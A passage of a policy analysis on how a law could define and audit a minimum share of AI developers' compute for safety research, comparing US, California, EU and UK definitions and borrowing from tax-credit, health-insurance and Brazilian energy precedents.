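- Discrimination tests: "discriminatory bias" is a possible source of systemic risk.
- Research into internal workings: a lack of explainability is another possible source.
- Dual-purpose training: a recital praises methods that reduce a risk while keeping a model's useful abilities.
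- Filters and weight security: the code gives both as mitigations.
- Benchmarks: the code lists them as an evaluation method, and a company needs them to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one.

The sum is 15 + 10 + 5 + 20 + 50 + 40 + 5 + 30 = 175 units, which is everything except "other work".

If the statute used the word "mitigation", even a strict auditor might have to accept filters and weight security, since both are plainly mitigations. The total would then be 15 + 40 + 5 = 60 units, enough to pass. For the EU code, the drafter's choice between "evaluation" and "mitigation" could matter more than how strictly anyone reads either term.

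The code's security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than one anybody can download. If a rival published the weights of a better model, the company's 5 units of security work could stop counting even if the company kept doing that work.

### The UK agenda: 2 or 9.5 percent

The UK agenda describes research, so a strict auditor would exclude every routine test and count only the 20 units of research into models' internal workings. An auditor who also applied the limit in *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, which concerns dangerous AI systems outside human control, might count nothing if those 20 units went to working out how a model does arithmetic.

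The broad reading relies on the AI Security Institute's wording of its research areas as questions. The Institute asks how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to improve this, which fairly describes the dual-purpose training. It also asks how well current safeguards prevent misuse, which a product red team could claim to be investigating. Tests of whether an AI system will help with biological weapons fit the Institute's work on biology and chemistry. The broad reading therefore counts 20 + 15 + 10 + 50 = 95 units.

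Benchmarks are harder to include because techUK (2025) summarizes the evaluation part of the agenda as developing robust methods, and a company that runs a finished benchmark isn't developing a method. Running a filter for customers is an operating cost rather than research, and discrimination is no longer one of the institute's research areas.

### Passing without any research

The developer fails a 5 percent floor under all four narrow readings and passes under all four broad ones. Its score for the same work ranges from 1.5 to 17.5 percent, almost a twelvefold difference.

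The developer can also pass without doing any research into models' internal workings, the only item in the example that is clearly research. The table shows the narrow and broad shares if the developer closes that team and moves its 20 units of compute to other work, and if it instead triples the team's compute to 60 units by taking 40 from other work.

| Definition | Original | Research team closed | Research compute tripled |
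|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | 3% to 6% | 3% to 6% | 3% to 6% |
| California | 1.5% to 12% | 1.5% to 12% | 1.5% to 12% |
| EU code | 1.5% to 17.5% | 1.5% to 15.5% | 1.5% to 21.5% |
| UK agenda | 2% to 9.5% | 0% to 7.5% | 6% to 13.5% |

The developer would pass on every broad reading even without a research team, and tripling its research would not stop it from failing on the narrow American and European readings. Under the US order and California's phrase, as read here, the developer's score does not depend on its research.

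A company that needed to pass on the narrow US reading could run its discrimination tests five times instead of once, which would be much cheaper than doing research. This would raise the tests' compute from 5 units to 25 and the total from 30 to 50.

The dual-purpose training is often the deciding item. Suppose that an auditor in California accepts the weapons tests and a fraction $p$ of the training, but rejects everything else in dispute. The developer passes if

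$$15 + 50p \geq 50$$

so $p$ must be at least 0.7. Under the broad reading of the UK agenda, the other work already comes to 45 units, so a tenth of the training is enough. There is no agreed way to measure $p$. A company that needed a tenth would have little trouble finding it, while one that needed seven-tenths would have to argue that the training was mainly about safety, even though customers were paying for the result.

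### Counting something other than total compute

The results change again if the floor uses a different measure. Suppose 460 of the 825 units of other work serve customers. Excluding those and the 40 units for filters leaves a base of 500.

Suppose also that the company has 500 technical staff. Ten work on weapons tests, 12 on product red-teaming, 5 on discrimination tests and 30 on research into internal workings. Another 25 work on the dual-purpose training, 3 on filters, 40 on weight security and 5 on benchmarks.

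| Definition | All compute | Compute not used for customers | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | 3% to 6% | 6% to 12% | 5.4% to 6.4% |
| California | 1.5% to 12% | 3% to 16% | 2% to 18% |
| EU code | 1.5% to 17.5% | 3% to 27% | 2% to 26% |
| UK agenda | 2% to 9.5% | 4% to 19% | 6% to 15.4% |

The developer now meets the floor on the narrow US reading under either of the new measures, and on the narrow UK reading if the floor counts staff. The measures give different results because filters use a lot of compute but hardly any people, while weight security uses a lot of people but hardly any compute. On the narrow reading of California's phrase and the EU code, the developer still fails whichever measure the floor uses, so a better unit would not settle the dispute over wording.

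### The focus on particular models

Most of these results follow from the American and European legal texts being mainly about checking particular models or systems, usually ones that a company sells or is about to sell. The European Commission's *Recital 114* emphasizes evaluations before a model's first release, and California also ties its published risk summaries to releases. Research that might apply to many models, or to models that do not exist yet, does not clearly fit this focus.

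There are a few exceptions, but they are limited. The EU code has a category called "model-independent information", which includes research that can inform the assessment of several models. Signatories have to gather this information, but the methods Samwald and colleagues suggest, such as web searches, literature reviews and interviews with experts, mostly collect what is already known or believed.

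California's legislative findings mention that companies conduct internal research on the effects of their technology, but only to support the claim that access to information about AI capabilities would help public trust. CSIS notes that the federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends investing in interpretability, control and robustness. That list is close to what a floor would need to cover, but the plan is a policy document and puts no duty on developers. CSIS sees the same goals in various state bills, but none of the three enacted state laws requires a developer to invest in any of these areas.

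The UK agenda has the opposite emphasis, so its narrow reading covers none of the work that the other three narrow readings cover. The weapons tests count on the narrow American and European readings, while research into internal workings counts only on the British one. If a cautious legislature required work to satisfy all four definitions, nothing would qualify on the narrow readings. On the broad readings, only the weapons tests and the product red-teaming would qualify, and together they come to 25 units, half of what the floor requires.

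### Discrimination, slow harm and security

The definitions differ most clearly on discrimination. The 2023 order and the EU code cover it, while California's definition and the 2025 UK agenda leave it out. This affects only 5 units in the example, but a company that sells hiring software might devote far more units to it.

To add a slow harm to the example, suppose some of the other work studies whether years of using a companion chatbot make people dependent on it. The EU code would probably cover the study, because its examples of possible systemic risks include risks to public mental health. The UK institute has a research area for AI's effects on society. The study would not count in California, because dependence that builds up over years does not come from a single incident. Under the 2023 order, the size and speed of the harm don't matter, but the company would have to present the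 study as a structured test of the chatbot.

CSIS found security measures, such as protection against the theft of model weights, in every framework it compared except Anthropic's. Governments therefore broadly agree that developers should protect their models, but they differ on whether security is part of safety. Biden's order kept security separate from red-teaming, while California makes it part of a safety framework. The EU code lists it under "security mitigations", so a floor that covered only the code's "safety mitigations" would leave it out.

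The code's umbrella term, "systemic risk mitigations", covers both kinds and also governance, including the work of writing frameworks and reports. Including governance makes almost no difference to a count of compute, but if the floor were measured in money, the company could count part of its legal department's budget.

The totals also depend on the size of the developer's models. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If this developer's largest model were in the lower range, California's definition would not apply, and the developer's total under it would be zero on both readings. Its totals under the EU code would stay at 1.5 and 17.5 percent.

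## What a floor statute could borrow and what it would have to add

The gaps in the existing definitions are easiest to see when a drafter puts those definitions into a floor statute and a company's lawyer reads the result. The three clauses below are invented, and each completes the sentence "A large frontier developer shall use at least 5 percent of its compute each year for ..."

### Three draft clauses

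> ... AI red-teaming, meaning a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system.

This clause copies the core of the 2023 executive order's definition. As a result, it covers almost any planned test, even a search for ordinary bugs, but wrongly excludes repairs and nearly all research.

It is also easy to game. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute a year and in December is still 20 units short of its quota of 50. It could run an automated attacker against a chatbot it withdrew two years ago. This would count because the attack is structured and looks for flaws, and the old chatbot is an AI system. To prevent this, a drafter could require an imagined adversary, limit the clause to systems in use and refuse to count repeated tests. The clause would then set a respectable minimum for testing, but it still wouldn't require any research.

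> ... research whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, as California law defines that term.

This definition covers research on controlling models, how they work internally and safer training, including theory and experiments on small models. It follows California's definition in leaving out research on slow harms and on most attacks directed by a human hacker. Leaving out those attacks is harder to justify than leaving out slow harms.

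"Main purpose" is stricter than "intended to", since a company can't count a product upgrade merely because safety was one of its aims. But what counts depends on where the company draws the boundaries of a project. Suppose one team uses 30 units on detecting deception and another uses 25 on making a model better at long tasks. Only the 30 units count if the projects are separate. If the company merges them into a "trustworthy agents" project, more than half of the work concerns safety, so the company can argue that all 55 units count, which is enough to pass. An honest company with a project that is 45 percent about safety can't count any of it. The clause also doesn't specify whose purpose matters. A researcher may want to prevent a disaster while the executive who approved the compute wants a more reliable product.

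> ... work on any topic on the list of safety research priorities that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation publishes, as the Center amends it.

Under this clause, a federal agency decides what counts. Any work on a listed topic qualifies, whatever its aim. If "robustness" is on the list, a company can count teaching its shopping assistant to cope with misspelled orders. Work on topics the agency hasn't yet listed doesn't qualify. If researchers discover a new kind of failure in January and the agency revises its list every December, work on that failure earns no credit for almost a year, and a company short of its quota has a reason to keep its people on older topics.

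Companies would start gaming the list while the agency was still drafting it, by pressing the agency to add topics they already work on. The agency would need their advice because they have much of the expertise. A large developer could gain more from getting the word "reliability" onto the list than from years of clever accounting.

### Citing a document that can change

Incorporating a definition by reference takes fewer words than copying it into the statute, but it makes the duty depend on a text that someone else controls.

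Revocation is less of a problem for a statute that cites a specific provision, at least in American law. In *Hassett v. Welch* (1938), the Supreme Court held that such a statute takes the provision as it stood when the statute was adopted. A floor that cited section 3(d) of Executive Order 14110 while the order was in force would therefore probably have kept the definition after the order was revoked in January 2025. A general reference usually follows the law as it changes, as the Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019). If a statute had referred to "red-teaming as current federal policy defines it", developers might still have had a duty after the revocation, but no definition of what it required.

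New York's constitution forbids an act from incorporating an existing law except by inserting its text. Courts have read this narrowly, but a New York floor statute that cited California's definition would invite a challenge that copying the text would avoid.

The EU code of practice raises a different difficulty because its drafters wrote it for companies that chose to sign. It requires signatories to do what is "appropriate" and gives examples. If a statute made the code compulsory, courts would have to decide which examples were duties. Companies also helped draft the code, and they would have far more at stake in the next version if a spending quota depended on it.

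Foreign definitions can also fail simply because they refer to their own jurisdiction. The EU's definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the European market. If an American legislature copied it unchanged, the statute would cover research on a danger to Ohio only if that danger also met that test.

A reference to future versions creates the most serious legal problem, because it lets whoever edits the document change the law. Courts in several US states have struck down statutes that adopted future editions of outside codes for this reason. Federal courts are more tolerant when the editor is a federal agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which Congress set the aims and the Federal Communications Commission worked out what telephone companies had to pay. The official-list clause would probably survive if Congress told the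 agency what the list was for. The same clause would be much more vulnerable if it referred to the British institute's agenda instead of the American list.

Federal regulators mostly don't have this choice, because the Federal Register's rules limit them to one approved edition of any outside publication they incorporate into a regulation. That edition must also be reasonably available to the people it affects. The White House testing framework is unpublished, so it could hardly qualify.

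Freezing the text avoids the delegation problem, but frozen definitions of technology have become outdated. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 became obsolete in less than six years. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common, and its definition of the recordings covered by the Act excluded anything on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court found that the Act didn't apply and accepted that any manufacturer could escape it by passing music through a computer.

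A sensible compromise would put the core of the definition in the statute and let a domestic agency change the examples after public comment. Each change should take effect in the next calendar year, and projects already under way should keep their status for a fixed period.

### How the research tax credit excludes routine testing

Tax law has had to separate research from testing for decades. Since 1981 the United States has offered companies a credit for research spending, generally 20 percent of what they spend above a base amount. The detailed criteria for what qualifies as research are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*.

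The research must aim to remove a technical uncertainty about a new or improved product, process or piece of software. At least 80 percent of the research activities must be part of a "process of experimentation", in which the company compares possible solutions through modeling, simulation or systematic trial and error. The regulation excludes routine quality-control testing, routine data collection, market research and debugging a finished product.

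Two of its examples show the difference between research and routine testing. A food company wants to shred a product more finely, but nobody sells a thin enough blade and its usual material breaks, so it does research by trying a series of designs and materials. Another company changes the color of its widgets, buys the paint nozzle that a manufacturer recommends and does routine testing to check that it works as promised. Running an existing bioweapons test on next month's model resembles routine testing, while comparing several designs for a monitor resembles research if nobody knows which will catch sabotage.

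This wording is the most useful in any law in this area for excluding routine tests. But it doesn't separate safety research from capability research, since most capability research also removes technical uncertainty. Copying the whole regulation would also be a mistake, because it excludes work on a product once it is ready for sale, and some of the most valuable safety research is done on models that people already use.

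In the Seventh Circuit case *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), a shipbuilder claimed the research tax credit for 11 vessels of kinds it had never built before. An employee estimated that 87 percent of the production workers' time on one tanker went into features that differed from an earlier ship. The company attributed 60 percent of its lead engineer's time to design and development, although he also ran payroll, prepared bids and dealt with customers. The court rejected the claim. It accepted that the company had probably done some research, but building a new product isn't in itself experimentation, and the estimates couldn't replace records. Measuring how much cargo the finished tanker could carry was closer to quality control, because the company was checking a specification rather than comparing alternatives.

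An AI developer could easily make the shipbuilder's argument by claiming that its latest model was the first of its kind, so every test of it was research.

Union Carbide tested chemical treatments during ordinary production runs at two plants in Louisiana, sold the output as usual, and claimed the credit for all the raw materials. In *Union Carbide Corp. et al. v. Comm.* (2012), the Second Circuit allowed the credit only for the extra supplies that the research had required. The court held that counting materials the company would have bought anyway would create "an unintended windfall".

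Suppose a developer plans a training run of 100 units and adds 3 units to study how deception emerges during it. Under Union Carbide's reasoning, all 103 units would count, about twice what a 50-unit floor requires, while under the court's reasoning only the 3 added units would. A floor statute should state the court's rule explicitly, because the ruling relied partly on a kind of deference to the tax agency that the Supreme Court has since curtailed. One of the three judges also thought that Congress might well have meant to reward the full cost.

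### Health insurers and Brazilian electricity companies

The spending formula in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 comes closer to a floor. US health insurers must spend at least 80 percent of premiums, or 85 percent for large employers' plans, on medical claims and activities that improve the quality of care. The calculation excludes certain taxes and fees. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers.

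Claims are fairly easy to count, so the disputes are about quality improvement. The rules exclude activities that an insurer designs mainly to control costs, a distinction much like the one between safety and capability. In 2018 the federal health department let insurers skip the record-keeping and report 0.8 percent of premiums as quality spending. Ignoring taxes, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums, $790 million in claims and $3 million of real quality spending reaches 79.3 percent and owes $7 million in refunds if it keeps records. The flat allowance raises its ratio to 79.8 percent and cuts the refunds to $2 million, even though it spends no more on quality.

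A federal court in Maryland struck down the allowance in 2021. The following year the department changed its rules to count only expenses directly related to quality improvement, after finding that some insurers had included a share of costs such as office space and marketing. Drafters of a floor could expect the same behavior from developers, and they should not replace awkward records with an automatic allowance. The refund is worth copying, and a developer that missed its floor could pay the shortfall into a fund for independent safety research.

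Brazil already has a research floor for electricity companies. Under a law of 2000, generating and transmission companies must devote at least 1 percent of net operating revenue to research and development, and distributors divide a similar share between research and energy efficiency. In the usual split, a company spends 40 percent of the research money on its own projects, and the rest goes to a national science fund and to energy planning. A generator with net operating revenue of 1 billion reais would therefore owe 10 million and control 4 million of it.

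The regulator, ANEEL, judges projects on their originality, usefulness, relevance and cost. If it rejects any spending, the company has to return that money to its research account with interest. Disputes tend to be about originality, specifically whether a utility has developed something new or paid for engineering it needed anyway. Review after the fact protects the definition, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to choose a safe, modest project over an ambitious one that an examiner might not understand, a problem that advance rulings would ease.

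A larger fight was over money that companies had set aside but not used. In 2020 and 2021 the government redirected uncommitted research money, along with part of later contributions, to hold down electricity bills. Resources that are reserved but unused can be redirected, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. An AI floor should therefore count research that a developer has carried out, not money or compute it has reserved.

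### Defining research and dealing with mixed projects

These laws suggest better wording than any of the three draft clauses:

> Safety research means a planned inquiry into a question whose answer is uncertain at the start. Its main purpose must be to learn how to make AI systems less dangerous, and its results must be ones that could apply beyond the model under study. It excludes routine testing, the operation of safeguards, and resources the developer would have used anyway.

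An experiment in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one would pass, as would inventing a new test for deception. Running that test on each new release would not pass, and neither would filters or monitoring. The requirement that results apply more widely would sometimes exclude valuable work, such as an urgent investigation into one model's strange behavior. The statute would also need to list the dangers that "less dangerous" covers. The legislature could start from California's definition and add attacks that people direct.

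A list of topics is an unreliable way to define safety research because it can also cover ordinary product development. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposed a 25 percent tax credit for research in eight areas: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. The proposal describes the last area as "research on effective human-AI interaction paradigms", which could include designing a more convenient screen for a coding assistant. Axios reported in March 2025 that the group planned to press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package.

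The wording varied even within one organization. The memo describes the fairness area as work on "discriminatory outcomes". The group's own explainer, Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, describes it as ensuring that "all users enjoy comparable benefits". A study of a hiring tool that turns away older applicants fits the memo's wording well but the explainer's poorly, because the applicants aren't the tool's users. Both versions leave the definitions to the Treasury and the tax agency, which could consult NIST and others.

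The proposal guards against paying for existing work by requiring a company to spend more than it did the previous year. In Haykel's example, a hypothetical company with $40 million of qualifying research gets a credit on the whole amount. If it had spent $39.9 million the year before, the extra $100,000 would earn it a $10 million credit. The existing research credit avoids this by covering only spending above the base.

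A list cannot settle how to treat training that makes a model both safer and more useful, but the tax regulation has a rule for a similar problem. Research on software for a company's internal administration faces a stricter test than research on software that outsiders use, and some software serves both purposes. The company first separates any part that serves only outsiders. It may then count 25 percent of the research spending on the remainder if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10 percent of the remainder's use. It must estimate that use by an objective method, such as measuring processing time.

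A floor could do the same. If a developer used 50 units on dual-purpose training and could show that 10 served safety alone, it would count those 10 and a quarter of the other 40, for a total of 20. The fraction is arbitrary, but nobody would have to measure how much of each training step was about safety. The partial credit needs a cap, because without one a developer could meet a 50-unit floor with 200 units of dual-purpose training and no safety research. If partial credit could fill at most a fifth of the floor, it would contribute no more than 10 units.

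### The unit, the total and the records

For the total, a drafter could begin with the development-expenditure test in the FRONTIER Act or with Dean W. Ball's model statute. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) defines frontier AI research and development as any activity "intended to develop or train" advanced models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad intellectual ability. Because of the word "foreseeable", a company couldn't remove a project from the total by giving it a modest official goal if anyone could see that it would produce a more capable general model.

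The statute could use the same phrase to limit what counts toward the numerator, by presuming that work with a foreseeable aim of increasing general ability is not safety research. The presumption would need exceptions for some experiments, such as training a model to be deceptive in order to study it.

Ball's definition has two problems as a basis for a floor statute. Like the FRONTIER Act's test, it could leave some safety research out of the total. It also requires the ability in question to be "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a standard that companies could dispute at length. Ball wrote the definition to decide which developers must publish safety frameworks. His draft calls prescriptive regulation of a young technology inappropriate, so he would presumably not welcome the definition's use in a floor.

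Staff time is becoming a worse measure of research as AI agents do more of it. The R&D tax credit has a similar problem, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026) found no clear guidance on how AI-written code affects a company's claim. Measuring compute would count the agents' work but not grants or salaries, so a statute might require companies to report both compute and spending, and set the minimum in one of the two.

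*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, has the most developed plan for collecting such figures. Large developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their AI research, and would report any major change within four business days. The reports would use measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work in each of four categories. Companies' own estimates, such as the human hours an AI system replaced, would only supplement these measures. The statute would fix the categories and leave subcategories and measurement rules to a regulator.

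The blueprint sets no minimum for safety research, and its figures would need adapting before they could support one. It names only one category, "safety, evaluation, and oversight", which combines research with routine testing. The share of *autonomous* work is also different from the share of all work. AI agents could do 60 percent of a company's safety research while the company devoted only 1 percent of its compute to safety. But a regulator that already received these reports could add a line for total compute and separate research from testing.

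The blueprint's penalties are sensible for a reporting system. The blueprint would punish knowingly false statements and failure to keep records, and protect a company that corrects an honest mistake. It would also publish summaries for the safety category, so outsiders could question an implausible figure.

A floor statute could copy the tax rule that a company must keep records "in sufficiently usable form and detail" to support its claim. For each project, that might mean recording the question, the plan, the date, the models involved, the compute used and the result. A company should write down the question and the plan before the work starts. The tax regulation classifies dual-purpose software by the company's intent and the circumstances at the start of development, and a similar rule would make it harder for a company to claim a safety purpose after the fact.

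### Who decides, and who has to prove it

A tax examiner makes the first decision on a research credit, and courts hear appeals. The Seventh Circuit repeated the usual rule that a tax credit is a matter of "legislative grace", so courts read it narrowly and the company has to prove its claim. If a floor were enforced through penalties, the government would normally have to prove a violation, and courts would be reluctant to punish a company for a reasonable reading of unclear words. The same definition could therefore exclude a doubtful project from a credit but count it toward a floor.

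A floor statute can correct this by stating that work doesn't count until the developer shows it qualifies. It should also name an arbiter with technical staff. The arbiter could rule on large projects in advance, and a court could review its decisions. Published rulings would gradually build the accounting principles that Illinois's auditors lack.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), prefer a tax credit for safety research, partly because it can make such research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. A credit is also easier to administer, since a company that doesn't want examiners in its laboratory can decline the money. But the companies that decline may be the ones that neglect safety most, and a floor statute would apply to them.

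### Whether any definition would hold

A pessimist would say that all this drafting is wasted, because a company can spend the required share of compute on work labeled "safety research" without making AI less dangerous. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes the legal version, in which a rule relies on a substitute for its real purpose, such as this share of compute, and meeting the substitute no longer achieves the purpose.

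Repeatedly revising a threshold doesn't help if it uses the wrong measure. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit of this kind could work, but the government kept using the same measure until 2006.

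The same article recommends that statutes state their purpose, require periodic review and allow fast updates. It also notes that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, that agencies often treat reviews as a formality, and that federal rulemaking normally requires a public comment period, which slows updates. Even a determined regulator can be slow compared with the pace of AI development. After the Commerce Department restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned two of them to comply and sold those versions in China. The department closed that loophole a year later.

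The research credit gives some reason for optimism, since it has survived more than four decades of inventive claims. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes countering relabeling with the tax agency's experience, detailed documentation and industry benchmarks. The first two are promising, but benchmarks are a poor choice because many safety scores mostly track general ability.

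A rule can also be useful without fitting its purpose exactly. A speed limit of 55 catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to enforce than an order to drive safely. A fixed 25 percent credit for mixed work would be similarly crude. Counting whatever a company publishes, as the AI Futures Project suggests, is another attempt to replace a hard judgment with an easy one.

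Audits also need to be backed by penalties large enough to offset what a developer saves by cheating. Suppose a developer avoids $50 million of research by relabeling. California's maximum penalty is $1 million for a violation, so the developer would come out far ahead even if auditors always caught it. If it instead had to pay the shortfall, but auditors caught only one false claim in four, it would expect to pay $12.5 million. The penalty would have to be four times the shortfall, or $200 million, to eliminate the expected profit.

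On balance, the pessimist is right about topic lists and test scores but underestimates records. An auditor with good logs can tell whether a job ran, whether it repeated an old test and whether the company had planned it anyway. Auditors are much less able to establish purpose, because two teams can run identical training for different reasons. Regular revision won't reveal purpose either, so a drafter would gain more by capping mixed work than by perfecting the definition of safety.
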